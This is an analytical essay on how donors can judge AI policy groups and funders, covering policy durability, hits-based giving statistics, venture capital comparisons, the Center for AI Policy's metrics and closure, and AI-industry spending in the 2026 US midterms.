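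The political scientist Eric Patashnik uses the term "policy durability" for whether a reform sticks or becomes a platform for further change. Teles and Schmitt give examples. US airline deregulation survived strong early opposition because the reform itself created pressure to keep it. Existing airlines rebuilt their routes and new airlines entered the market, so a return to the old rules would have hurt companies with money and lobbyists. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, gradually unravelled. Each industry that wanted its tax break back stood to gain a lot, while the taxpayers who benefited from a simpler system had little reason to fight any single change.

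Their third example is the trading of permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. By 2012, a year after their article came out, newer pollution rules had made those permits almost worthless, though emissions stayed low. For a donor who cares about impact, the level of emissions is a better thing to check than whether the policy lasted in its original form.

How long a measure lasts depends partly on how hard it is to undo. A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and a company can rewrite its own policy. A statute is harder to repeal, but the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were vulnerable because they had not yet taken effect. Companies that had not yet paid to comply had a strong reason to ask for more time, and defenders had no results to cite.

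Rules against future AI dangers have a further weakness, which follows from Leicht's point about early costs and late benefits. If the rules work, no disaster happens, and the people they saved don't know it. Unlike the airlines that defended airline deregulation, those people don't form a lobby to defend the rules.

Institutions have lasted better so far. The American AI Safety Institute continued after the policy it developed alongside had ended, though with a new name and a changed mission. When a success is recent, an evaluator can already ask who would lose if a future government reversed it, and whether the group has a plan to defend it. Teles and Schmitt recommend asking about such a plan when funders can't wait years to see what happens.

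### When there may be no time to wait

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to use the longest feasible time horizon. But some people expect transformative AI within a few years. If they are right, a twenty-year record will come much too late to help anyone decide what to fund.

Here is a simple way to see the trade-off, with invented numbers. A donor is choosing between two groups, only one of which will achieve anything. Early signs would pick out the right group 60% of the time, and five more years of evidence would raise that to 80%. But each year there is a chance h that it becomes too late for either group to make a difference. The chance of backing the right group in time is then:

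act now: 0.60

wait five years: 0.80 × (1 − h)⁵

If h is 2%, waiting gives 0.72, which is better. If h is 10%, waiting gives 0.47, which is clearly worse. The two choices are equal when h is about 5.6%. So a donor can prefer weak early evidence to strong late evidence without being certain that transformative AI is close. In practice, the donor can also fund both groups a little and look again after a year, which is usually better than either extreme.

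An evaluator can hold a group to its own forecast of AI progress. If a group expects transformative AI by 2030, its plan has to work by then, so it can't also ask its donors to wait until 2040 for its relationships to produce results. A group that expects slower progress may fairly ask for longer.

Advocates often promise interim goals, such as a number of cosponsors or a first state law, but Teles and Schmitt warn that these early signs can mislead. A modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust the people who campaigned for it and mobilize its opponents. SB 53 could lead to stronger rules in California or prevent them.

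Readiness for the next period of political interest is a more useful sign. Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that interest in AI safety has risen and fallen quickly. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone's suggestions for such periods include drafting rules that can't pass today, so that they are ready if an incident revives interest.

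An evaluator can check this kind of work without waiting for the incident, by looking at when a draft was written and asking a lawyer whether it would work. In early November 1991, just before Carter's first briefing, the Harvard study would have been a better guide to what was coming than opinion in Congress. But having a draft ready is only a modest sign that it will be used, because many good drafts never get the chance.

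People in the field have also tried to judge themselves early. *Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, looks back at the AI safety community's "plan" as the author understood it in mid-2024. The plan was to buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments by AI companies to hold back if their models became dangerous, and then to use AI systems to help solve the technical and policy problems. The author, who helped set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, thinks the community largely carried out the plan.

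The verdict in *Have we already lost?* after two years was gloomy. Voluntary commitments by single companies seemed unlikely to hold, since other companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's and Anthropic had loosened its own. The Trump administration had opposed or revoked many of the measures the author had counted as progress. AI was also improving fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility, which left less time for slower plans.

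But *Have we already lost?* answers no. Most government AI safety institutes still existed, and many had grown. The American public remained very sceptical of AI, though more because of jobs and electricity than extinction. Some developments were both bad and good news. Fast progress leaves less time, but it also gives officials real incidents to examine instead of abstract arguments. The community had put most of its talent into Anthropic and lost much of its independence, but the paper also counts Anthropic's unexpected competitiveness as a reason for hope.

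This is more candid than most annual reports, and it compares results with a plan. Its main weakness is that the author described the plan in 2026, after seeing how things had gone, and wrote the posts very quickly. One reader replied that the plan belonged to one circle around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately pursued different ones. The series also mixes failures of the plan with bad luck, such as the result of a presidential election. If the author's circle had published the plan in mid-2024 and said what would count as failure, and by when, readers in 2026 could have checked which parts had failed.

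## What does a record show when most bets are expected to fail?

Waiting longer doesn't make a funder's record much easier to judge if the funder never expected most of its projects to work. Coefficient Giving practises hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Good and bad funders of this kind will both have long lists of failures.

### The case for long shots

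Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, made the case for this approach in 2016. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average result of making the same bet many times. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which draws on his essay, gives the example of a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, is equally promising:

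0.10 × 5,000 = 500

Karnofsky expected hits to be rare, but he pointed to a few in the history of philanthropy that were enormous. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. He also thought donors were well placed to take these risks, since they don't answer to voters or shareholders. An idea with strong evidence and wide support probably already has funding, so the best remaining opportunities tend to look odd.

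This led Karnofsky to give up some ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It would take advice from staff members' friends, though it would disclose those ties to the people making the decision and look for opposing views. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they would be right.

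Coefficient Giving's current principles are more cautious. It tries to fund only groups with clear goals and outputs that it can inspect, and it turns down a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant over a risky one with a higher estimate. Staff also forecast each grant's odds of success and track how those forecasts turn out.

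Some of the funder's hits are in policy. For example, it was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more housing and has since won large zoning reforms in California and New York. Its disappointments include post-COVID-19 advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which had early momentum but never secured most of the proposed funding. It doesn't list an AI policy grant among its hits or its disappointments.

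### The missing rate of return

Donors can't learn from famous successes how often policy grants succeed. In his 2013 review of policy philanthropy, Karnofsky looked for evidence of this rate. He made the question easier by counting any effect on policy as a success, whether or not the policy did good. He asked several people who study advocacy, including Frank Baumgartner, Mark Schmitt and Steven Teles, whether anybody had systematically studied a large number of philanthropic efforts to change policy. He concluded that he wasn't going to find any such work. At best he might find case studies of particular policy changes, and the largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to assess.

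Karnofsky was still optimistic, because money seemed to go further in policy than elsewhere. All American lobbying cost about $3 billion a year, while global health aid came to about $30 billion. A donor who spent $1 billion a year on policy would have outspent the 18 largest American think tanks combined. This is a good argument that a donor can become a major player in policy fairly cheaply, but it doesn't show what major players achieve with their money. Karnofsky called it a rough heuristic and said the comparison might be unfair.

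Without a base rate, it's hard to tell whether three hits in a hundred grants is a good record. An evaluator can still work out how much a record could show under different assumptions.

### Twenty bets and no hit

Suppose that each grant by a good funder has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, and each grant by a weaker funder has a 1% chance. Both make 20 grants, and the result of one grant has no bearing on the others. Their chances of having no hit at all are:

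good funder: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

weaker funder: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The good funder is five times as good as the weaker one, but still has more than a one in three chance of having no successes in 20 bets. The weaker funder is 2.3 times as likely to have such a record (0.82 / 0.36). An evaluator who first thought a funder was equally likely to be either kind should, after 20 failures, lower the chance that it is the good kind from 50% to 30%. That is a real change, but most people would want stronger evidence before cutting off a funder's money.

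The good funder would have to make 59 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. A large foundation can make that many in a year, but a single policy group can't run that many campaigns. A group that runs three long-shot campaigns in five years has an 86% chance of no hits if it's good and a 97% chance if it's weak, so a record with no hits is very little evidence of which it is.

### When every bet needs the same event

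These calculations assume that the bets succeed or fail independently, and in AI policy they often don't. A funder that made 20 grants in 2024 to promote federal AI regulation in the United States had largely made one bet on who would win the presidential election.

Suppose that none of the 20 grants can succeed unless a particular policy window opens, and the chance of that is 30%. To keep each grant's overall chance of a hit at 5%, the good funder's grants must have a 16.7% chance once the window is open (0.05 / 0.30). The weaker funder's grants must have a 3.3% chance. An empty record can now come about in two ways. Either the window stays shut, or it opens and every grant fails anyway:

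good funder: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.833²⁰ ≈ 0.71

weaker funder: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.85

The ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.2, so a record with no hits is nearly useless as evidence. Making more grants hardly helps. Even with a thousand, the good funder would still have a 70% chance of no hits, because that's the chance that the window never opens.

| Bets | Good funder has no hit | Weaker funder has no hit | Ratio |
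|---|---|---|---|
| 3 separate bets | 86% | 97% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 separate bets | 36% | 82% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 59 separate bets | 5% | 55% | 11 to 1 |
| 20 bets on one window | 71% | 85% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 bets on one window, which opened | 3% | 51% | 19 to 1 |

The last row is the encouraging one. If a funder had 20 grants waiting for the window and got nothing when it opened, there's a strong case that the grants were poor. If the window stayed shut, the lack of results is no evidence either way. So before counting failures, an evaluator should ask what had to happen for each project to matter, and whether it happened.

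Some AI policy work is meant for situations that will probably never happen. A group might draft a treaty that would be useful only if the United States and China decided to limit the training of the most powerful AI models. If the chance of that is 5%, the draft has at least a 95% chance of going unused, however good it is. It might still be worth writing, because such a treaty could matter enormously and there might be no time to write a good one later. Experts can check the quality of the draft now, but it's harder to check whether the 5% estimate is right.

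A group that prepares for unlikely futures can explain each one that doesn't happen by saying the odds were always low. One miss is weak evidence against its judgement, but several unrelated misses are stronger evidence. Suppose the group gave ten unrelated events a 30% chance each, and none of them happened. If its estimates were right, the chance of that was only about 3% (0.7¹⁰), so it probably overrates the futures it works on. If it had given each event a 5% chance, the chance of seeing none would be about 60%, and the misses would be little reason to doubt its estimates. The lower the odds a group gives, the more misses it takes to show that its estimates are too high.

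### One success can carry the average

Venture capitalists, who invest in start-ups, have worked this way for decades, and their results are measured in dollars. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looked at American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% of them ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of the total gross return. The researchers had to estimate the final value of many of the companies, but other plausible estimates gave similar results. Google is the best known of the winners. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in it in 1999, and the investment was worth over $4 billion by the time Sequoia sold its stake in 2005.

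With payoffs this unequal, a funder's average depends mostly on whether its record includes one of the rare successes. If 100 equally good funders each make 100 grants, and each grant has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, about 37 of the funders will have no hits, 37 will have one, 18 will have two and 8 will have three or more. Those eight will look at least three times as effective as the funders with one hit, but only because of luck. People are also most likely to hear about those eight.

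Even one hit is weaker evidence than it seems. Go back to the funders with 20 separate grants each. About 64% of the good ones and 18% of the weaker ones will have at least one hit. If only one funder in ten is good, then out of 1,000 funders, 64 good ones and 164 weaker ones will have a hit to show. The chance that a funder with a hit is a good one is:

64 / (64 + 164) ≈ 0.28

That's nearly three times the starting 10%, but most funders with a hit are still weak. The Nunn-Lugar Act may have justified everything Carnegie spent on avoiding nuclear war, but on its own it doesn't show that Carnegie was good at choosing grants.

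A second hit does much more to distinguish good funders from weaker ones. About 26% of the good funders will have two or more hits, against 1.7% of the weaker ones, a ratio of about 16 to 1. This again assumes that the hits are independent. If the first success made the second easier to get, as seems to happen in venture capital, the pair is weaker evidence of good judgement.

### Do successful investors stay successful?

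A venture capital firm usually raises a new fund every few years, so researchers can check whether a good fund tends to be followed by another. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) ranked 1,408 American venture funds that started between 1984 and 2015, comparing each with others from the same year. When one of a firm's funds finished in the top quarter, its next one did too 45.1% of the time. If past results made no difference, the figure would be about 25%.

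But investors have to choose before the final results are in. A fund can take a decade or longer to finish, and a firm typically asks for money for its next one three to five years in, or sooner. When Harris and colleagues ranked the previous funds on the figures available at that point, the 45.1% fell to 33.5%. For funds raised after 2000 it was 30.4%, which is not much better than chance.

Investors who insisted on a good record may even have earned less. After 2000, firms' first funds returned on average 1.45 times what the same money would have earned in the stock market. Funds whose predecessor looked like a top-quarter fund at the time returned 1.37 times. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but these returns give little support to backing only firms that have already done well.

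*Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) shows that skill can be real but very hard to detect. Across private equity, which includes venture capital and the buying of whole companies, the top quarter of firms had expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than the bottom quarter. In venture capital, however, results depended mostly on luck. An investor would need to see 25 or more of a venture firm's past funds to identify it as top-quarter with reasonable certainty, which would take over 70 years if the firm raised a fund every three years.

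There is also some doubt that the lasting differences come from skill in choosing companies. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) looked at individual investments instead of whole funds, using data on 46,013 investments from 1961 to 2008 (IESE Business School, 2019). For each additional company among a firm's first ten that went public, the share of its later companies that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher. That is an increase of about 8%, since fewer than one in five investments went public.

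Nanda and colleagues found that venture capital firms' early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which firms could not do consistently. But the successful firms kept better access to investments. Entrepreneurs choosing between offers will accept less money from a prestigious firm, and other investors want to join its deals. So a firm that was only lucky at first can keep outperforming its rivals because better companies come to it.

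Something similar could easily happen in AI policy. If a group has one famous win, officials may return its calls and the best candidates may apply for its jobs. A job seeker might reasonably want to join such a group even if the win was luck. A donor should be more careful, because other groups may lose some of what this one gains. If an official would otherwise have taken much the same advice from a less famous think tank, giving that advice improves the famous group's record without improving the policy.

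This makes it harder to know how to apply one of Coefficient Giving's current principles, which is to look for people and teams with strong track records. Coefficient Giving calls the link between past performance and future results one of its most consistent findings, though it gives no figures. The venture capital research suggests that past success can predict future success and still be a poor guide to who has good judgement.

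A funder's confidence when it makes a grant may not be a better guide. Kerr and colleagues obtained records from a large, successful venture capital firm whose partners had scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed. The records covered only companies the firm had backed, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting bad ones.

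### Where the comparison with investors breaks down

A venture investment ends in a sum of money, so people can agree that Sequoia profited from Google even if they disagree about why Google succeeded. When a policy grant seems to succeed, somebody has to estimate how much good the policy did and how much of that good to credit to the grant. Evaluators of policy grants therefore lack the reliable figures for results that the researchers who found so much luck in venture capital had.

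Investors can also stop early. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result means that the project's chance of success is really 10%. The project would then be worth $890 on average:

0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890

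Since the test comes out well only one time in ten, it's worth paying up to $89 for it. Venture capital firms similarly put a little money into many companies and much more into the few that do well in early tests. They have largely avoided renewable energy producers, because those have to build a large, expensive plant before anyone can tell whether the idea works.

Much policy work looks more like the energy plant. A campaign for a new law may have to run for years before anybody knows whether the law can pass. Early signs, such as meetings and friendly replies, don't separate good campaigns from bad ones very well. So a funder may have to pay for most of a failed campaign before finding out that it won't succeed.

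An investor normally can't lose more than the money invested, but a failed campaign can leave its cause worse off than before. Coefficient Giving recognises this and considers the worst plausible case as well as the best. An evaluator therefore can't simply count every failed project as zero. A funder with one great success and several campaigns that set back their own cause might have a worse record than a funder that achieved nothing.

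Venture capital researchers can rank funds only against others that started in the same year, which keeps a firm from getting credit for starting in a lucky one. In the data that Harris and colleagues used, the average fund that started in 1996 returned 4.17 times what the stock market would have, and the average fund that started in 1999 returned 0.75 times. Evaluators could likewise compare AI policy groups that worked in the same country in the same years, though there are far fewer of these groups and they may have had very different aims.

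### Does the approach excuse every failure?

If a funder says in advance that most of its grants will fail, critics can fairly ask what result would count against it. Open Philanthropy, one such funder, held a stricter view when it was still a project called GiveWell Labs. It would fund work that might fail, but only if it could recognise, document and publicly discuss the failure. It thought other philanthropists fell short on this.

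*An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) explains that Open Philanthropy at first expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results. By 2018 it planned an informal call about every six months instead, because following single grants closely "isn't very informative" when most are long shots. Policy and advocacy groups had rarely succeeded or failed clearly. They often did roughly what they had promised without getting the result they wanted, which Davis considered fine and what a hits-based funder should expect.

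If a grant had a 10% chance of success and failed, the failure alone tells us little. But not every grant is a long shot. Open Philanthropy paid for a programme to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. Only 58 did, partly because American farms were less interested than Open Philanthropy had expected, and it decided not to renew the grant. The clear target made this failure easy to see. Even so, two of the farms later obtained 59 more visas for Haitian workers by themselves, and Davis acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might have stopped too soon.

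The charge is strongest when a funder treats its hits as proof of good judgement and its failures as normal. If a funder with 20 separate grants starts with a 50% chance of being the good kind, getting one or more hits raises that chance to 78%, and having none lowers it to 30%. A funder that counts hits in its favour therefore has to count a lack of hits against itself. If an empty record shows nothing, as when there was never an opportunity to change policy, the funder shouldn't claim that the record supports its approach either.

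The blogger Peter Hurford tried to settle the matter with data. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, he found the approach plausible but worried that it could amount to giving at random if the bets were poorly chosen. Its success stories might also reflect survivorship bias, with people remembering the bets that worked and forgetting the rest. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, to anyone who could find out.

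One version of the study would have taken the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and divided the total value of their biggest hits by everything they had spent. Choosing foundations by size instead of fame was a sensible way to avoid picking only the winners. A later version would have compared five foreign aid funders that took big risks with five that preferred proven programmes. Judges would have assessed four of each funder's ten largest grants without knowing which funder had made them. A weakness of this plan was that it left out small early grants to unknown people, which hits-based giving is supposed to favour.

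Nobody tested the idea. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the study wasn't feasible in that form, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the records that did exist typically began after 2000. So the attempt didn't supply the rate of return that Karnofsky had found missing four years earlier.

Defenders of hits-based giving can reply that a funder is still open to criticism, because people can check its whole portfolio and its stated predictions even when single grants show little. If a funder makes 40 separate grants and gives each a 10% chance of becoming a hit, it should expect about four hits. On those figures, the chance of getting none is only 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰), so a funder with no hits almost certainly set its figures too high. Open Philanthropy staff were already scoring their own predictions when a grant came up for renewal in 2018, so the data for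 such a check should exist.

Whether the reply works in practice depends on what the funder predicts and who can see the predictions. *Hits-Based Giving* says that staff track their forecasts, but not how accurate the forecasts have been. A donor deciding whether to follow the funder's lead would need that information, along with the total number of grants and a definition of a hit written before the results came in. The predictions also have to cover the large successes that are supposed to make up for everything else. A funder could accurately forecast which grantees will publish their reports on time and still badly overestimate how often those reports change a law.

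## Do meetings, bills and elections won give a usable score?

A funder that backs long shots may wait years for one to succeed. People often judge AI policy groups by counting meetings, bills and election wins, because these come much sooner and look objective.

### A group with 406 meetings

The new group that Akash had helped with draft legislation was the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). From June 2023 it lobbied Congress to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and to create a government office that could block a system's release. In spring 2025, when CAIP was close to running out of money, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations with an unusually full account of what it had done.

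CAIP had never had more than ten full-time employees. In under two years it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 mainstream news stories. It had also published 122 blog posts, 70 newsletters, 16 podcast episodes and 14 research papers. The appeal didn't raise enough. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025, laid off most of its staff and estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month to start again.

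CAIP's total of 406 meetings over seven quarters could mean 58 people seen seven times each, or 406 people seen once. CAIP said it met most of the staff who handled AI policy about once a quarter. Green-Lowe wrote that legislative directors and committee lawyers met CAIP repeatedly and also contacted it for advice. That is more useful to a donor than the total because, as he admitted, even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer. The experiments with state legislators also give little reason to think that an average briefing changes anyone's position.

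Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office more power or protected the financial independence of safety officials. These edits are much better evidence of influence than CAIP's meetings, because one can compare a draft before and after an edit. But none of the three bills passed, and CAIP wouldn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington's norms. Outsiders therefore had to take the edits on trust, although they had an exact number for the meetings.

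After CAIP closed, a former employee wrote that they didn't really know what its impact was. The employee thought CAIP had been building relationships for a critical moment that had not yet come.

### Why the funders declined

Open Philanthropy told CAIP it thought highly of the group's policy ideas, but said CAIP's counterfactual impact didn't clear an especially high bar for groups that lobby, which get less favourable tax treatment. It also doubted CAIP's political skills, and found its lobbying record better than it had first thought but still not strong enough. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said CAIP was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. Advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP earlier, thought other groups had caused more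 policy changes, but didn't name them.

None of them gave Green-Lowe a target that CAIP had missed, and he still didn't know how many bills a group should be able to edit for $2 million. One donor did describe a method of estimating how much good a group's proposed laws would do and then asking how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, whose proposals were less likely to pass than most but would do far more good if they did. The method also doesn't measure how much closer the group brought a bill to passing.

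There may have been more ordinary reasons. The former employee heard from several people that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Two members of the founding team also left early. Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had given far too much weight to one co-founder's departure, but no funder has confirmed this.

One reader of the appeal replied that outsiders can't judge such a group because they don't know whether it is offending officials, taking up time that officials would have given to better groups, or proposing things that could never pass. The big funders know more and had all declined, so a small donor should be wary of stepping in. Funders also have strong reasons not to publish their criticisms, so their silence doesn't mean they have none.

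Following the funders is sensible for a donor with one afternoon to spend on the question, but it works best if the funders reached their views separately, and there are signs that they didn't. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. CAIP also reported hearing that third parties had told a funder that CAIP wasn't a good opportunity. Several refusals could therefore rest on the opinions of two or three people. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted specific criticism, such as the names of people CAIP had offended, but nobody gave him any.

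### Points for meetings

Green-Lowe had spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services. Applicants there could see in advance how they would score, with up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI funders to publish similar lists. For work with Congress, he suggested that they count:

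- meetings with politicians
- events that draw a significant number of politicians
- favourable mentions in the mainstream press
- endorsements that congressional offices include in their press releases
- edits to bills, taking account of how much each one matters

A group that tries to influence the executive branch or the courts could count its edits to regulations or how often judges cite its legal briefs. Funders could still overrule the score if they wrote down why.

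The best argument for a written list of what earns points is that people can criticise it. The Long-Term Future Fund had its staff score each application from −5 to +5 and at one time required an average of 2.9, but applicants couldn't see what earned a point. One of the fund's managers had suggested a common unit, the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would earn 100 micro-dooms, so a funder could compare a lobbyist's work with a research paper. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult to get right.

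Another grantmaker objected that if meetings earned money, groups would book hundreds of them with staff who didn't matter. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a reasonable guide when people are rewarded for raising it.

Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers. A group has 100 working days. A meeting with a junior staffer takes one day to arrange and prepare, and has a 0.1% chance of changing a decision. A meeting with a committee's lawyer takes five days and has a 3% chance. If the group spends all its time on one kind of meeting, the expected number of changed decisions is:

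junior staff: 100 meetings × 0.001 = 0.1

committee lawyers: 20 meetings × 0.03 = 0.6

A funder who pays by the meeting would get five times as many meetings and a sixth of the influence. This can happen without anyone cheating, because if groups choose their own methods and funders renew the grants of those with the most meetings, the groups that prefer junior staff will grow.

Green-Lowe's answer was to score the quality of the meetings too, and to keep adding factors until the list matched what the funder wanted. He pointed out that a shelter that finds a way to get more people into clean beds has done what its funder hoped for. That is true because a night in a bed is a large part of what the funder is paying for, whereas a meeting is worth little unless it leads to something. Scoring a meeting's quality also requires the kind of personal judgement that the list was supposed to limit.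 Edits to bills are a better measure because an office has to agree to each one, although a group could still collect trivial edits if nobody weighed their importance.

### Counting lawmakers in Britain

ControlAI also publishes counts. Leticia García Martínez, who ran many of its briefings, reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024. Only about a third sat in the House of Commons, with a similar share in the House of Lords and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have much less say over AI law. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

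The number of public supporters is a better measure than the number of briefings. A politician who signs takes a public position that anyone can check and opponents can quote later. But signing is much easier than defying a party leader in a vote. The British government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so 100 supporters outside the government may matter less than one minister. Some signatories may also have agreed with ControlAI before it briefed them.

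### Most attempts to change policy fail

Bills seem better to count, since many of these groups want a law, and there is a base rate to compare against. Frank Baumgartner, one of the scholars Karnofsky had asked about success rates in policy philanthropy, published it with four other political scientists in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue each had most recently worked on, and followed the resulting 98 issues between 1999 and 2002.

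On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. The side defending the status quo usually won, often without having to do much. A group's money, staff and similar advantages explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.22.

This finding makes a group's budget a weak reason to expect success, but it doesn't show that money is useless. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and when both sides had rich allies, their money could cancel out. Wealthy interests had also won many of their battles years earlier, so existing policy already suited them.

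How to read a group's score depends on the base rate of policy change. Suppose two AI groups have no effect on anything. One opposes new rules on ten issues and the other supports them. If policy stays the same 60% of the time, the opponent will appear to win about six times and the supporter about four times at most, since some changes won't be the ones it wanted. A supporter who wins five out of ten has therefore done better relative to chance than an opponent who wins six. Even that isn't much evidence of influence, because a group with no effect and a 40% chance on each issue would win five or more out of ten 37% of the time.

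The 98 issues are old, had nothing to do with advanced AI, and already had active lobbyists. A single bill has much worse odds, because Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. Green-Lowe had a point when he blamed the failure of the three bills CAIP had edited on a Congress that passed almost nothing.

A bill count can also miss real successes. Congress often puts the text of a small bill into a large must-pass one, such as the annual defence bill, and the original then counts as a failure. CAIP had submitted fifteen proposals for the defence and spending bills when its money ran out. Conversely, a group can improve its count by endorsing popular bills. The former CAIP employee cited research showing that bills with more endorsements attract more cosponsors, but this may be partly because groups prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to do well.

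A simple count of laws passed also gives every law equal weight. The vetoed SB 1047 scores zero and the narrower SB 53, which was enacted, scores one, regardless of how each would affect safety.

### Forty-one winners out of 48

Elections have clear winners, and the AI industry's spending made the American midterms of November 2026 look like a test. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85%) won. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed 17, and 10 (59%) won. NDTV Profit reported these figures shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still undecided, so the group could end up with 43 wins.

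Sources differ even on how much was spent. The two networks spent at least $117 million between them, according to figures from NDTV Profit. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats for all AI super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The larger figure may include spending that the smaller one leaves out, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida, which isn't a seat in Congress.

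The 85% win rate mostly reflects which candidates Leading the Future chose to back. Many were in safe seats, where one party is nearly certain to win, and most of the about $10 million it spent on the general election went to such seats. Its candidates in riskier races did badly. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, the network's Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost.

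Donors may have reasons to back safe candidates other than improving their score. Someone in a safe seat may stay in Congress for twenty years and may be more willing to listen to a donor. But in that case the donation should be judged by what the member does in office, since the victory itself shows almost nothing.

The losses aren't a reliable test either. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a group's score depended partly on how many Republicans it had backed. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). With a national swing that large, she might have lost whatever the AI industry did. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, though the group did better with Democrats (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

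Counting seats and counting money can also give different impressions. In *Election results*, Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's political spending, looked at what AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had spent on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. Using figures from election night, White classed the spending as successful in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But 28% of the money, $37.6 million, had gone to the losing side, because the donors lost some very expensive races and many of their wins were cheap.

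A winning candidate may also disappoint the group that paid for the ads. Leading the Future's candidate for governor of Florida, Byron Donalds, won, but he had publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Many of the ads didn't mention AI, so voters had little chance to endorse the network's views. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one such ad, paid for by an AI super PAC, which praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs.

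### The Bores primary

Most of the money went to primaries. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

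Bores was running for an open House seat in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the winner of the June Democratic primary was very likely to go to Congress. He came second in the primary. According to later figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

The losing side had almost twice as much money, which fits Baumgartner's finding that resources predict little. But it's hard to say whether Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat. The field was crowded, and WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported the day before the vote that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised his profile. The attacks may have improved his result even though he lost.

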